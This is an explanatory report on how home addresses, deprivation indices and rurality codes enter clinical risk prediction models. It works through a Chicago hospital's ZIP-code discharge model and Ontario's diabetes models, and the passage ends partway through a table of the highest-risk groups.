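# Geographic and Rurality Features in Clinical Risk Prediction Models: Fairness and Safety Risks

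## How a home address becomes a predictor

A clinical risk prediction model estimates the chance that a person will develop an illness, be admitted to hospital or die within a set time. Doctors use these estimates to decide whom to treat, and health systems use them to decide where to send nurses, money and follow-up calls. Many of these models learn from population health records, which cover most of a population or insurance scheme and include claims, hospital stays, disease registries and general-practice files. These records rarely contain a person's income, schooling or housing, but they nearly always contain an address, so model builders use the address as a substitute. QRISK, the heart risk score that doctors in England use, includes the deprivation of the patient's neighbourhood, as does one version of PREVENT, the American Heart Association's 2023 heart risk equations. Other models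 use a rurality code, a health region or map coordinates.

A patient's location can improve a prediction, for instance by correcting an underestimate of risk in poor districts. It can also act as a proxy for race, reflect how clinics keep records, or mislead when the model is used in a new region or a boundary changes. Much of this depends on how the address was converted into a number.

### From postcode to census area

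Marie, an invented patient, is 62, has diabetes and lives on the edge of Kenora, a town of about 15,000 people in north-western Ontario. The province's health insurance registry holds her date of birth, sex and address. *Accuracy of matching residential postal codes to census geography* (Pinault, Khan and Tjepkema, 2020) explains that researchers usually receive only the postcode, often for reasons of confidentiality.

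The Canadian census publishes its most detailed results for dissemination areas, which hold 400 to 700 people each, so a program has to decide which area Marie lives in. This is usually easy for a city address, because 85.3% of Canadians with an urban street address have a postcode that matches a single dissemination area. But Marie has a rural postcode, and Pinault and colleagues found that only 13.9% of Canadians with rural postcodes have one that matches a single area, while 62.9% have one that matches five or more.

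When a postcode covers several census areas, Statistics Canada's *Postal Code Conversion File Plus (PCCF+)* assigns one at random, with odds proportional to population. Suppose Marie's postcode covers five areas with 700, 600, 500, 400 and 300 residents, and she lives in the one with 400. The tool then has a 16% chance of assigning her the right area (400 out of 2,500). Across a province, this method reproduces the distribution of the population fairly well, but Marie's own record probably lists the wrong neighbourhood.

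The same tool supplies a latitude and longitude. Pinault and colleagues cite earlier work that put the median distance between this point and the true home at 0.16 to 0.33 km in communities of at least 10,000 people, and at 5.60 km in rural areas. Canada Post can also retire a postcode and later reuse it in a different place, so an old record may be matched to the wrong town.

The last geographic feature is the health region, an administrative area through which a health system plans or delivers care. For Marie, the tool looks it up in a boundary file. Researchers can also define regions by where patients travel for care. *Rethinking rurality* (Skinner, Wong and Colla, 2022) compared rural and urban health using the 306 hospital referral regions of the United States, which come from the Dartmouth Atlas project. The project first assigned each ZIP code to the place where most of its older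 hospital patients went, then merged those places according to where people travelled for heart procedures or neurosurgery. These regions match where patients get care more closely than counties do, though about 12% of patients still go outside their region.

### Building a deprivation score

An area deprivation index scores the poverty or disadvantage of a small area, and everyone who lives there receives that score. The Townsend score, a British index, is among the simplest. *Deprivation in England, 1971–2020* describes its four inputs: the percentages of unemployed people, households that do not own their home, households without a car, and households with more than one person per room. The calculation first takes the logarithm of the unemployment and overcrowding percentages, because a few areas have extreme values. It then converts each figure to a z-score, its distance from the average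 in standard deviations. If 30% of an area's households have no car, the average is 20% and the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, the area scores +1 on that item. The index is the sum of the four z-scores.

Marie's area would be scored with an Ontario index. *2021 Ontario Marginalization Index* (Matheson, Moloney and van Ingen, 2023) describes four separate scores based on 18 census items. The score closest to poverty, "material resources", covers schooling, lone-parent families, income from government transfers, unemployment, low income and homes in need of major repair. Principal component analysis, a statistical method, sets the weights by finding the combinations of items that account for most of the variation between areas. The index then sorts areas into fifths, from 1 (least marginalised) to 5 (most), and Marie is assigned her area's number.

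The best-documented set of weights belongs to the US Area Deprivation Index, which Singh devised in 2003 and the University of Wisconsin now publishes online as the Neighborhood Atlas. Petterson (2023), in *Deciphering the Neighborhood Atlas Area Deprivation Index*, recalculated the index for every block group, a census area of 600 to 3,000 people. The table gives the 17 items and their weights, where a minus sign marks an item that falls as deprivation rises. The last two columns show how much each item contributes to the score of an area at the 85th percentile of deprivation on every item, first with z-scores and then with the raw figures.

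| Census item | Weight | Share of score, z-scores | Share of score, raw figures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 150% of poverty line | 0.1037 | 9.4% | 0.0% |
| Below poverty line | 0.0977 | 7.1% | 0.0% |
| Income disparity | 0.0936 | 8.2% | 0.0% |
| Very little schooling | 0.0849 | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| 12 or more years of schooling | −0.0970 | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| White-collar work | −0.0874 | 8.4% | 0.0% |
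| Unemployed | 0.0806 | 5.2% | 0.0% |
| Single parents | 0.0719 | 5.8% | 0.0% |
| Owner-occupied homes | −0.0615 | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Crowded homes | 0.0556 | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| No motor vehicle | 0.0694 | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| No telephone | 0.0877 | 4.7% | 0.0% |
| No plumbing | 0.0510 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Median income | −0.0977 | 7.8% | 34.7% |
| Median home value | −0.0688 | 4.5% | 64.1% |
| Median rent | −0.0781 | 6.2% | 0.5% |
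| Median mortgage | −0.0770 | 6.4% | 0.7% |

The two columns differ because dollar amounts are much larger numbers than rates. A median home value of $96,800 is 0.721 standard deviations below the average, so it contributes −0.721 × −0.0688 = 0.05, about as much as the other items. The raw $96,800 times the same weight is −6,660, far larger in magnitude than the 0.02 contributed by a poverty rate of 0.21 with a weight of 0.0977. Petterson showed that the Neighborhood Atlas uses the raw figures. His own raw version had a correlation above 0.9999 with the published scores, while a version with z-scores reached only 0.72. The published index is therefore in effect a weighted average of income and house prices. It ranks nearly all of Washington, DC, where houses are expensive, among the least deprived 30% of the country.

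In *Estimation of Mortality via the Neighborhood Atlas and Reproducible Area Deprivation Indices*, Gladish, Phillips and Rehkopf (2026) rebuilt the index with z-scores, new weights and updated income and education cut-offs. This moved 26.2% of block groups by at least 20 percentile points. The published version overstated rural deprivation by 5.8 points on average. The average error for urban areas was about zero, but only because large errors in both directions cancelled out. Some of these shifts come from the new weights and cut-offs rather than from correcting the z-score mistake.

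When the Neighborhood Atlas revised its method in July 2023, 89.4% of block groups changed percentile, about a fifth of them by ten points or more. A model trained on the old scores would have received different scores for most block groups after this routine update.

The components of these scores also need checking. One of the four Ontario scores measures the share of recent immigrants and of people who identify as a visible minority. In Statistics Canada's Canadian Index of Multiple Deprivation, the national score for "situational vulnerability" includes the share of residents who are Indigenous. A modeller who adds such a score has added information about the neighbourhood's ethnic make-up, even if the column's name doesn't mention it. The Ontario index also leaves out Indigenous reserves and settlements, partly out of respect for Indigenous control of data. If Marie lived on a reserve,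 her score would be blank, and a model that treats blanks as a separate category could learn to recognise people who live on reserves.

### Rural by one rule and urban by another

A rurality code is an official category or score that places an area on a scale from urban to remote. The Rurality Index for Ontario combines population size and density with travel time to a basic and to an advanced referral centre. The Government of Ontario's *Learn more about the Rurality Index for Ontario score* lists Pembroke at 51, Kenora at 80 and the most remote communities at 100.

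The province's rural affairs ministry uses a different rule. According to OMAFRA's *Rural Ontario socioeconomic data and information resources*, everything outside a census metropolitan area is rural, and such an area needs at least 100,000 people. By that rule, Kenora is as rural as any other small town outside a metropolitan area. Statistics Canada classifies the town as a census agglomeration, a smaller kind of urban centre, and City Population's *Kenora (Canada)* also lists it as one. A study that counts only places outside both metropolitan areas and agglomerations as rural would count Marie as urban. Statistics Canada's classification sorts smaller places by commuting to work, and the agency cautions that it does not precisely measure access to goods and services. For a diabetic patient, travel time to a specialist probably matters more than commuting patterns.

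American researchers also have to choose a definition of rural. The Rural-Urban Continuum Codes grade counties from 1 to 9, and the Rural-Urban Commuting Area codes grade census tracts from 1 to 10, so a remote village in a county with a large city can be urban under the first and rural under the second. The review *Measuring rurality in health services research* counted eleven definitions and five geographic units in the studies it covered. The choice can change results. For example, *Conceptualizing rurality* cites work on rural Texas in which colorectal cancer rates varied considerably with the code used. Du Plessis, Beshiri and colleagues (2001) add in *Definitions of Rural* that two definitions can give the same number of rural people but classify different people as rural.

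### What a model does with these numbers

Logistic regression, the traditional method for risk scores, adds up weighted inputs and turns the sum into a probability. For a risk p, a simple version might read:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + 0.03 × age + 0.10 × deprivation fifth + 0.004 × rurality score

The weights here are invented. Moving from the least to the most deprived fifth adds 4 × 0.10 = 0.4 to the sum, which multiplies the odds by about 1.49. A risk of 5% rises to 7.3%, and a risk of 30% rises to 39%. The coefficient of 0.10 is the same for Marie and a well-paid surgeon next door, and the same in Toronto and Kenora, unless the builder adds a term that lets it vary.

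A decision tree splits patients into two groups using the input and cutoff value that best separate those who had the outcome from those who did not, then splits each group again. Modern versions, called gradient-boosted trees, add up the outputs of hundreds of small trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. In *Developing Machine Learning Algorithms on Routinely Collected Administrative Health Data*, Harish, Ravaut and colleagues (2022) used gradient-boosted trees for four Ontario models because they suit large tables of records.

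Given coordinates, such a model can split patients at "longitude west of 94°" and then at "latitude south of 50.5°". Together with the provincial border, these splits mark out a corner of Ontario around Kenora and Lake of the Woods. No health authority defined this area, and it has no name. The model might then split the patients there by age or number of clinic visits, so living in the area can raise one patient's score and lower another's. Rural coordinates are often several kilometres off, so some people near a boundary are placed on the wrong side of it.

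### Why place predicts health records

The most obvious reason a home address might predict health is living conditions, such as poverty, bad housing, poor food and polluted air. Skinner and colleagues found that in the most rural quarter of American hospital regions, 4.50% of older people on Medicare, the public insurance for those over 65, died in a year, against 3.95% in the most urban quarter. A wholly rural region had a death rate 0.70 percentage points above a wholly urban one before adjustment for deprivation, and 0.02 points above after it. They concluded that disadvantage drives the difference, not the quality of rural hospitals. However, their measure of deprivation, a national ranking from 1 to 100 called the Area Deprivation Index, appears to be the Neighborhood Atlas version. If so, they adjusted with an index that depends mostly on house prices and incomes and overstates rural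 deprivation.

Access to care also affects the records. In the same study, at equal deprivation, a wholly rural region spent about $2,270 less per person a year than a wholly urban one, after adjustment for local prices. The lower spending could reflect thrift or care that people never got. The study's interpretation leans towards thrift, since a slightly larger share of people in rural regions had a yearly primary care visit (80.8% against 77.4%). A model that predicts spending treats both as lower need, a form of label bias that matters for rural patients in Medicare's own risk score.

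A home address can also predict how completely illness is recorded. A diagnosis enters the data only if someone sees a doctor and the clinic enters a code. Suppose that many people around Kenora go to hospital in Winnipeg, Manitoba, and that Ontario's files miss some of those stays. A tree model trained on those files would find few admissions west of 94° and would score everyone there as low-risk. *Validating 8 Area-Based Measures of Social Risk for Predicting Health and Mortality* (Limburg, Rehkopf and colleagues, 2025) found that, among 2.8 million American patients, area scores generally predicted diagnoses of hypertension, diabetes and kidney disease better than a person's own education or poverty did, but the personal measures predicted death better. Recording differences might help explain this, because diagnoses depend on visits and coding, which vary by place, whereas the state registers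 nearly every death. The study did not test this explanation, and neighbourhoods may simply affect chronic disease more than they affect death.

Finally, places differ in who lives there. A nursing home raises the death rate of its census area even if the area is no less healthy to live in. Matheson and colleagues note that immigrants often arrive in Canada in better health than people born there, so a district with many recent immigrants can look healthy for reasons unrelated to its air quality or medical care. Of these four explanations, only living conditions and part of the last one concern how ill people are.

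### Proxies, averages and boundaries

A proxy is an input that carries information about a trait the model does not include. In a hypothetical district of 1,000 people, an ethnic minority makes up 160 of the 500 residents in the north half and 40 of the 500 in the south half. The model has no column for ethnicity, but knowing that someone lives in the north raises the chance that they belong to the minority from 20% to 32%. If the model scores northern residents too low, the error affects 80% of the minority (160 of 200) and 42.5% of everyone else (340 of 800). Proxy discrimination occurs when reliance on a proxy leads to worse treatment of a legally protected group, and the law has its own tests for it.

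The ecological fallacy is the mistake of judging a person by the average of an area. If 40% of the 500 people in an area have low incomes, enough to put it in the most deprived fifth, treating every resident as poor is wrong for 300 of them. In a comfortable area of the same size where 8% have low incomes, assuming that nobody is poor misses 40 people. Limburg and colleagues found correlations of 0.11 to 0.33 between area scores and personal measures, so at best one explains about 11% of the variation in the other. The area score is therefore a weak stand-in for Marie's income, but it can still be useful because the neighbourhood itself may matter. Limburg and colleagues also found that Singh's index with proper z-scores was the best or nearly the best predictor of the three diagnoses in rural areas too, though nearly every measure predicted less well there. The Neighborhood Atlas version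 did not predict hypertension in small towns and rural areas.

The modifiable areal unit problem is that results change with how boundaries are drawn. For example, a square might contain four neighbourhoods of 500 people each, with 200 poor residents in each of the two western neighbourhoods and 50 in each of the two eastern ones. Dividing the square into north and south gives both halves a poverty rate of 25%, while dividing it into west and east gives rates of 40% and 10%. Matheson and colleagues describe a real case, the East Toronto health sub-region. Its average puts it in the most marginalised fifth of Ontario for material resources, yet it contains pockets of low, moderate and high marginalisation.

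Recommendations on the size of the area conflict. Matheson and colleagues recommend the smallest unit, to limit the ecological fallacy, while Pinault and colleagues suggest larger units for rural groups, to limit errors in matching postcodes to areas. Neither option works well for Marie, because only 44.1% of people with rural postcodes match a single area even when the areas are whole municipalities.

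Foryciarz, Gladish and colleagues, in *Incorporating area-level social drivers of health in predictive algorithms*, favour considering area-level social indices because they are public, well studied and available where personal data are not. A model that includes them may also generalise better to populations with a different social mix. The researchers advise model builders to first map how social conditions cause the outcome, then choose the index, area size and census year to fit. They also warn that an index can reinforce unjust patterns of care, and that most indices were designed for purposes other than prediction.

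### Measuring the error and the harm

A model can rank people well and still get their risks wrong. The AUC is a standard measure of ranking accuracy. It is the chance that the model scores a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. *Predicting adverse outcomes due to diabetes complications with machine learning* (Ravaut, Sadeghi et al., 2021) reported an average AUC of 0.777 on 265,406 Ontario patients.

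Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches the share of people who have the outcome. Ravaut and colleagues checked it by sorting predictions into 20 equal bins and comparing the predicted and observed rates in each. A simpler check is the observed-to-expected ratio, which divides the number of events that happened by the number the model predicted. A ratio above 1 means the model underestimates risk.

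Suppose a model predicts hospital admission for 1,000 rural and 4,000 urban patients with diabetes. It predicts 60 rural admissions and 90 occur, an observed-to-expected ratio of 1.5. It predicts 320 urban admissions and 290 occur, a ratio of 0.91. Overall, it predicts 380 admissions and 380 occur, so the ratio is exactly 1 and the errors stay hidden unless someone checks the ratio for each group. The AUC among rural patients doesn't reveal the problem either if every rural score is two-thirds of what it should be, because the patients' ranking is unchanged.

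The error affects care when it puts a patient on the wrong side of the threshold, the score above which a person is offered treatment or extra care. If patients who score above 10% get a weekly call from a nurse, and the model gives Marie 8% when her risk is 12%, she gets no call. If she then enters hospital with a foot infection that a nurse would have caught, the wrong score has caused a safety harm. There is also a fairness harm if rural patients as a group get fewer calls than their illness warrants.

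Safety and fairness problems can occur separately. A model that underestimates risk by a third for both urban and rural patients endangers patients without favouring either group. A model that predicts next year's spending may have a ratio of predicted to actual spending of exactly 1 for rural patients, and still cause nurses to be sent to urban patients ahead of equally ill rural patients, because less was spent on the rural patients' care in the past.

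## A Chicago hospital's discharge model and the ZIP code

University of Chicago Medicine, a hospital group, wanted to shorten hospital stays, so its data analysts built a model to predict which patients would go home soonest. The group planned to give those patients a case manager, who arranges what a patient needs before leaving, such as a ride, home nursing or an insurer's approval. *Ensuring Fairness in Machine Learning to Advance Health Equity* (Rajkomar, Hardt and colleagues, 2018) describes the case in one paragraph. Marshall Chin, a co-author who is a doctor and professor of healthcare ethics at the University of Chicago, gave a fuller account in an interview, UChicago Medicine's *How to make software algorithms for health care fair and equal*.

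According to Chin, the analysts began with clinical data and found that adding the patient's ZIP code made the model better at identifying short stays. But patients from poor or predominantly Black neighbourhoods tended to stay longer, so the improved model would have steered case managers towards patients who were mostly white, better educated and better off. Chin says the analysts were "horrified" when they saw this.

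The two accounts differ in some details. Rajkomar and colleagues ask readers to imagine a hospital whose model combined clinical and social data, and mention only in their conclusion that the case comes from Chicago. They write that the analysts and the hospital's Diversity and Equity Committee identified the problem together, but Chin says the analysts saw it first and then went to the committee. Chin describes what "would've happened", which implies that the version with the ZIP code was never used to assign case managers. Neither account reports the model's accuracy with or without the ZIP code, the difference in length of stay between neighbourhoods, or the number of patients. No evaluation of the model or its effect on patients appears to have been published.

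### How better predictions moved help away from poorer patients

Starting with the patients closest to leaving made some sense. A patient who is nearly ready to go may be waiting for one signature, and a case manager who gets it frees a bed that day.

Suppose two patients of the same age arrive with the same kind of pneumonia, one from a rich ZIP code and one from a poor one. A model with only clinical data predicts a three-day stay for both. In the hospital's past records, similar patients from the rich ZIP code went home sooner, so a model that includes the ZIP code might predict 2.5 days for the first patient and 3.5 for the second. If that pattern holds, both new predictions are more accurate. The hospital then assigns case managers to patients in order of predicted stay, shortest first, until none are left. Adding the ZIP code has moved the first patient up the list and the second down,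 and it does the same to many other pairs.

The model's predictions may have been accurate, with good calibration and AUC in every neighbourhood. The problem was the allocation rule, which prioritised patients with short predicted stays for help. This differs from the label bias that affects rural patients in Medicare's risk score, because a hospital counts days in the same way for everyone.

### How much stays vary by race and ZIP code

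The Chicago figures are missing, but larger datasets show the same pattern. *Racial/ethnic and socioeconomic variations in hospital length of stay* (Ghosh, Geisler and Ibrahim, 2021) analysed 1,432,683 discharges from New York State hospitals in 2014, adjusting for age, insurance, diagnosis, chronic illness, hospital and other factors. Among patients who went home, Black patients stayed 5.23 days on average and white patients 4.98. Patients from the poorest quarter of ZIP codes by household income stayed about 0.16 days longer than those from the wealthiest quarter.

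A ZIP code could also act as a proxy for race. In the New York data, 50.6% of Black patients lived in the poorest quarter of ZIP codes, compared with 14.5% of white patients.

A second study, *Trends in Medical and Surgical Admission Length of Stay by Race/Ethnicity* (Ghosh, Unruh and colleagues, 2021), used 22.5 million admissions in New York, New Jersey and Florida from 2009 to 2014. Among patients discharged home, the gap in length of stay between Black and white patients was 0.27 days in 2009 and 0.23 in 2014, and the gap between poor and rich ZIP codes was 0.14 days in both years. Among patients discharged to places such as nursing homes and rehabilitation units, the income gap grew from 0.03 to 0.26 days. The two studies share the 2014 New York records, so they are not fully independent. In more recent data, *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* also reports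 longer stays for Black patients and for the lowest income group in both Maryland and Florida.

The pattern has exceptions. Among New York patients on Medicaid, the public insurance for people with low incomes, Black patients who went home had slightly shorter stays than white patients (5.50 days versus 5.54). Hispanic patients overall stayed no longer than white patients, although 45.9% of Hispanic patients lived in the poorest quarter of ZIP codes. A model that learned to predict long stays for patients from poor ZIP codes might therefore overestimate the stays of some Hispanic patients.

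White patients in New York were also older than Black patients (63.4 years against 57.7) and had slightly more recorded chronic conditions. A model that used only age and illness might have predicted longer stays for White patients and placed them lower on a list that starts with the shortest stays. If Chicago's patients were similar, adding the ZIP code would have removed an accidental advantage for Black patients.

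These gaps are small, and a gap of 0.16 days would barely change who gets help. Suppose a richer and a poorer group of equal size each have predicted stays that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two days, and case managers see the 20% of patients with the shortest predicted stays. With a gap of 0.16 days, about 21% of the richer group and 19% of the poorer group would get a case manager. With a gap of a full day, the shares would be 27% and 13%. The analysts' alarm suggests that the Chicago gap was larger than New York's, or that the hospital's model used the ZIP code as a proxy for factors that the New York study adjusted for, such as insurance. The published accounts do not show whether either explanation is correct.

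### The same scores in the opposite order

The table shows eight invented patients in a hospital with two case managers, each with time for one patient. The barriers are obstacles to going home that a case manager could clear, such as having no ride or no help at home. The model with the ZIP code predicts every patient's length of stay exactly, while the clinical model is wrong by one day for everyone. The neighbourhood gap is much larger than New York's so that the effect is visible with eight patients.

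| Patient | Neighbourhood | Barriers | Predicted days, clinical data only | Predicted days, with ZIP code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ann | Richer | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben | Richer | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| Carl | Richer | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Dora | Richer | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Ed | Poorer | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Fay | Poorer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Gus | Poorer | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Hana | Poorer | 3 | 5 | 6 |

If the hospital helps the two patients with the shortest predicted stays, it selects Ann and Ed, one from each neighbourhood, when it uses the clinical model. When it uses the more accurate model with the ZIP code, it selects Ann and Ben, who both live in the richer neighbourhood and have no barriers. If a case manager saves half a day for each barrier a patient has, the hospital saves half a bed-day with the clinical model and none with the ZIP code model.

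If the hospital helps the patients with the longest predicted stays, the model with the ZIP code picks Hana and Gus, who have six of the eleven barriers, and their case managers save three bed-days. The clinical model picks Hana and Dora, and their case managers save two. Under this rule, using the ZIP code directs more help to the poorer neighbourhood.

Reversing the order works here because the patients with long stays also have the most barriers. If Hana instead needed six days of intravenous antibiotics, no case manager could shorten the treatment. Length of stay combines the days a patient medically needs with the days lost to delay, and only the delay is useful for assigning case managers. A hospital that recorded when doctors judged each patient fit to leave could train a model to predict the delay directly.

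### What the hospital did and what each remedy costs

Chin reports that the analysts worked with James Williams, the hospital's director of diversity, equity and inclusion, and with the Diversity and Equity Committee. According to Rajkomar and colleagues, they designed a local checklist for building and deploying models. Neither account reproduces the checklist or mentions whether the hospital dropped the ZIP code, changed the allocation rule or abandoned the model.

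Dropping the ZIP code is the simplest remedy, and retraining the model without it (ablation) would show how much accuracy is lost. In the example, every prediction becomes wrong by a day, which also matters for planning beds and staffing. Rajkomar and colleagues advise against relying on this approach, which computer scientists call "unawareness". They argue that removing inputs may make predictions worse for all patients, and that a complex model can infer a trait from the remaining data. Insurance type would probably help a model infer race, since 30.1% of Black patients in the New York study had Medicaid, against 10.4% of white patients.

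Another remedy keeps the ZIP code but changes the thresholds. Rajkomar and colleagues call the goal equal allocation, meaning that each group gets its proportionate share of a resource. The hospital sets a separate cut-off for each group so that the same fraction of each qualifies:

P(predicted stay ≤ t₁ | richer neighbourhood) = P(predicted stay ≤ t₂ | poorer neighbourhood)

In the example, the thresholds t₁ and t₂ are one day and three days. One in four patients in each neighbourhood qualifies, and the case managers go to Ann and Ed. Dropping the ZIP code selected the same two people, but separate thresholds let the hospital keep its accurate predictions for other uses.

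Separate thresholds make the selection less accurate in this example. If the hospital wants to find patients who will leave within two days, a single threshold selects Ann and Ben, who both do. Separate thresholds select Ann and Ed, and Ed stays for three days. Nobody in the poorer neighbourhood leaves within two days, so any rule that selects someone there will make the same kind of mistake. Rajkomar and colleagues describe the general conflict, which is that no useful model can give two groups both equal allocation and equal error rates when the outcome is more common in one group than the other.

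Splitting case managers' time evenly between richer and poorer patients could save more or fewer bed-days than helping only richer patients. Ghosh, Unruh and colleagues cite earlier projects that cut average stays by 0.3 to 0.7 days. Suppose, for illustration, that case managers see 1,000 patients a year and save 0.7 days for each richer patient and 0.3 days for each poorer patient. Helping only richer patients saves 700 bed-days a year, and an even split saves 500. If poorer patients have more removable barriers and the figures are reversed, helping only richer patients saves 300 and an even split still saves 500. The hospital would need to know how much a case manager shortens stays in each group, which a length-of-stay model does not estimate.

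Equal shares may also give a neighbourhood less help than it needs. The poorer neighbourhood in the example has nine of the eleven barriers but gets half of the case managers. If the hospital already helps patients with the longest stays first, equal shares would move help from Gus to Dora and lose a bed-day. Rajkomar and colleagues suggest that a hospital might first adjust the target shares for relevant differences between groups, such as their other illnesses.

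Their clearest case for equal allocation is one where past treatment was unfair. If doctors sent too few Black women with chest pain for urgent heart procedures, a model that reproduces those decisions will look accurate and continue to miss these women. A lower threshold for them would equalize the rates. But it could also send the heart team to more patients who don't need it, and doctors might learn to ignore the alerts.

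*Mapping of machine learning approaches for description, prediction, and causal inference*, a review of the health and social sciences, cites a systematic assessment in which fairness criteria reduced model performance and brought debatable gains in fairness. That finding is about fairness criteria in general, so it does not show how separate thresholds would have affected the Chicago model.

Rajkomar and colleagues also discuss equal performance, meaning that a model is equally accurate for each group. This would not have helped in the example, because the model with the ZIP code is already perfect for both neighbourhoods. They advise measuring, before launch, both a model's accuracy and how it would distribute resources, with representatives of the affected groups taking part in the review. The hospital can first run the model without acting on its scores, then introduce it gradually and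 keep monitoring it. These checks take staff time and may delay the launch, but they do not make the model less accurate. Counting who would have received a case manager would have exposed the Chicago problem.

*Machine Learning, Health Disparities, and Causal Reasoning* (Goodman, Goel and Cullen, 2018), an editorial published alongside the article, argues that a hospital also needs to understand why outcomes differ. It describes a hypothetical model that withholds further cancer treatment from patients predicted to die soon. Stopping may be appropriate if a minority group's tumours resist the treatment for genetic reasons, but it would be unfair if the group died sooner because doctors had treated it badly, even though the predictions could be identical. In Chicago, a long predicted stay could likewise reflect severe illness, the lack of a ride home or poor communication with staff, and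 each calls for a different response.

Where the causes remain unclear, Goodman and colleagues recommend randomised trials to test whether more people are better off with the model than without it, and whether every identifiable group gets some benefit. One group's gain cannot offset another's harm. A discharge model could pass the first part of this test by freeing many beds and still fail the second if patients from poor ZIP codes waited longer for a case manager.

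## Ontario's diabetes models and neighbourhood data

Researchers in Ontario can work with a whole province's records, rather than one hospital group's as in Chicago, because a single public insurer covers almost every resident. In 2021 a team from the University of Toronto and Layer 6 AI, a machine-learning group owned by TD Bank, published two models trained on these records. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model Using Administrative Health Data* (Ravaut, Harish and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes. The second model, from Ravaut and colleagues, predicts hospital care for complications such as amputation among people who already have diabetes.

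Both models use gradient-boosted trees and similar data, including the make-up of each person's neighbourhood. Yet people from neighbourhoods with many immigrants and ethnic minorities are common among those with the highest scores in the onset model and scarce among those with the highest scores in the complications model. A province that used both models to allocate money would therefore identify different neighbourhoods as most in need.

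### Predicting three and five years ahead

The complications model predicts whether a patient with diabetes will go to hospital for a complication during a three-month target window. For the window from January to March 2016, it uses the patient's records from January 2011 to December 2012, the observation window. It gets no data from the buffer, 2013 to 2015, so it has to predict three years ahead, which gives a health system time to act. The researchers then move all three periods forward by three months and repeat the prediction, so one patient can supply up to 24 examples.

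The onset model has a five-year buffer, so a forecast for early 2016 uses records from 2009 and 2010.

| | Onset model | Complications model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People in the study | 2,137,343 | 1,567,636 |
| Outcome | New diabetes | Hospital or ambulatory visit for one of five complications |
| Observation window | 2 years | 2 years |
| Buffer | 5 years | 3 years |
| Target window | 3 months | 3 months |
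| Inputs | Over 300 | About 700 |
| AUC | 0.803 | 0.777 on average |
| Scale of census data | Areas of 400 to 700 people | First three characters of the postcode |

The complications model's AUC ranges from 0.689 for amputation to 0.844 for dangerously high or low blood sugar. In both studies, the researchers trained the model on data from earlier years and tested it on different people in 2016. They picked those people at random from the whole province, so every region could appear in both training and testing. The AUCs therefore don't show how either model would perform in a region missing from its training data.

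### Which inputs come from the address

The onset model uses census figures and two scores from the Ontario Marginalization Index to describe the dissemination area where a person lives. One score measures material deprivation, and the other, called ethnic concentration, reflects how many residents are recent immigrants or visible minorities.

The complications model uses census figures such as neighbourhood income, unemployment and ethnic concentration. Ravaut and colleagues linked these to the first three characters of the postcode, which mark a district that usually holds thousands of people. This avoids assigning Marie at random to one of several dissemination areas, but it averages her neighbourhood with places that may be far away. The team also dropped any category that applied to fewer than 1% of cases, which would have removed nearly every postcode district as a category of its own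 and left only its census profile.

Area data probably matter most for people with little recorded care. Only 23.4% of patients in the onset study had any laboratory results. Ravaut and colleagues note that for someone with no recorded care during the two-year window, the only inputs with values are fixed ones, such as sex and country of birth. Someone in a remote district who sees no doctor because there are none nearby would therefore get a score based almost entirely on demographic data and an address.

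In both 2021 articles, the researchers describe their other geographic inputs only as "residence statistics". *Diabetes Mellitus Forecasting Using Population Health Data in Ontario, Canada* (Ravaut, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2019) gives more detail about an earlier onset model, which used latitude, longitude, rurality and membership of a Local Health Integration Network, one of the 14 health regions through which the province then planned care.

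### How place ranked in the earlier and related models

The 2019 study covered 146,371 people, about half of whom developed diabetes, and compared several kinds of model on the same data. To rank the inputs, the researchers measured how much each one raised or lowered each prediction, then summed the absolute values across the test patients. They used SHAP values to measure these effects for the trees and the logistic regression.

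Gutierrez, Volkovs and colleagues later built two related models. One, described in *Risk stratification for COVID-19 hospitalization* (2021), predicted hospital admission among 36,323 Ontarians who tested positive for the virus in 2020. The other predicted avoidable admissions, for conditions such as asthma and heart failure, among people aged 65 to 74.

| Model | AUC | Rank of place inputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
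| 2019 onset, logistic regression | 0.777 | Five health networks in the top ten, the highest 4th |
| 2019 onset, neural network | 0.786 | Longitude 5th, non-rural residence 10th |
| 2019 onset, gradient-boosted trees | 0.799 | None in the top ten |
| COVID-19 admission, gradient-boosted trees | 0.848 | Latitude 3rd of 18 |
| Avoidable admission, gradient-boosted trees | 0.805 | Latitude and rural residence in the top 20 |

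The first three rows show why a ranking is weak evidence about the effect of place. The people and inputs were the same, yet place looks important in two models and minor in the most accurate one. Logistic regression gives each health network its own yes-or-no column, and a network with many residents gets a large total because its column affects many predictions. Longitude, rurality and network also overlap, so a model can use any of them for the same information. Ravaut and colleagues concluded from the rankings that location affects the probability of diabetes, but the rankings show only that the models used location, not that location causes diabetes.

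Address data carried some information. The researchers had matched people with and without diabetes by age and sex, so those traits could contribute little. A model trained only on fixed personal data still reached an AUC of 0.626, so most of its accuracy must have come from inputs such as place, country of birth and date of arrival. But 15 of the 963 inputs were enough for an AUC of 0.791, and laboratory results dominated the highest-ranked inputs. For a one-year forecast, place may add little once a patient has had a blood sugar test.

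The COVID-19 model started with 133 inputs, which Gutierrez, Volkovs and Poutanen (2021) list in its supplement, *COVID-19 Risk Stratification*. The team labelled ten of these geographical, including latitude, longitude, network number and rural residence, and four more were marginalisation scores. An automatic search for the best inputs kept 18, and latitude was the only one of those fourteen among them. Latitude's average SHAP value was 0.130, almost the same as the 0.132 for days since the last creatinine (kidney) test, though far below the 0.757 for age.

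Gutierrez and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned an association specific to Ontario. They suggest that latitude may partly reflect income and access to care, and they recommend updating the geographical data and retraining the model before using it elsewhere. The same caution probably applies to using the model in Ontario at later dates, because the team randomly split patients from the first months of the pandemic into training and test groups, so both groups shared the same local outbreaks and hospital practices.

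### Who reaches the top 1%

In the onset study, Ravaut and colleagues ranked the test examples by predicted risk, divided them into groups, and described each group. A higher area score means a more marginalised neighbourhood. The last row describes the people who actually developed diabetes.

| Group | Mean age | Immigrants | Ethnic concentration | Deprivation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Top 1% | 58.3 | 38.8% | 4.22 | 3.63 |
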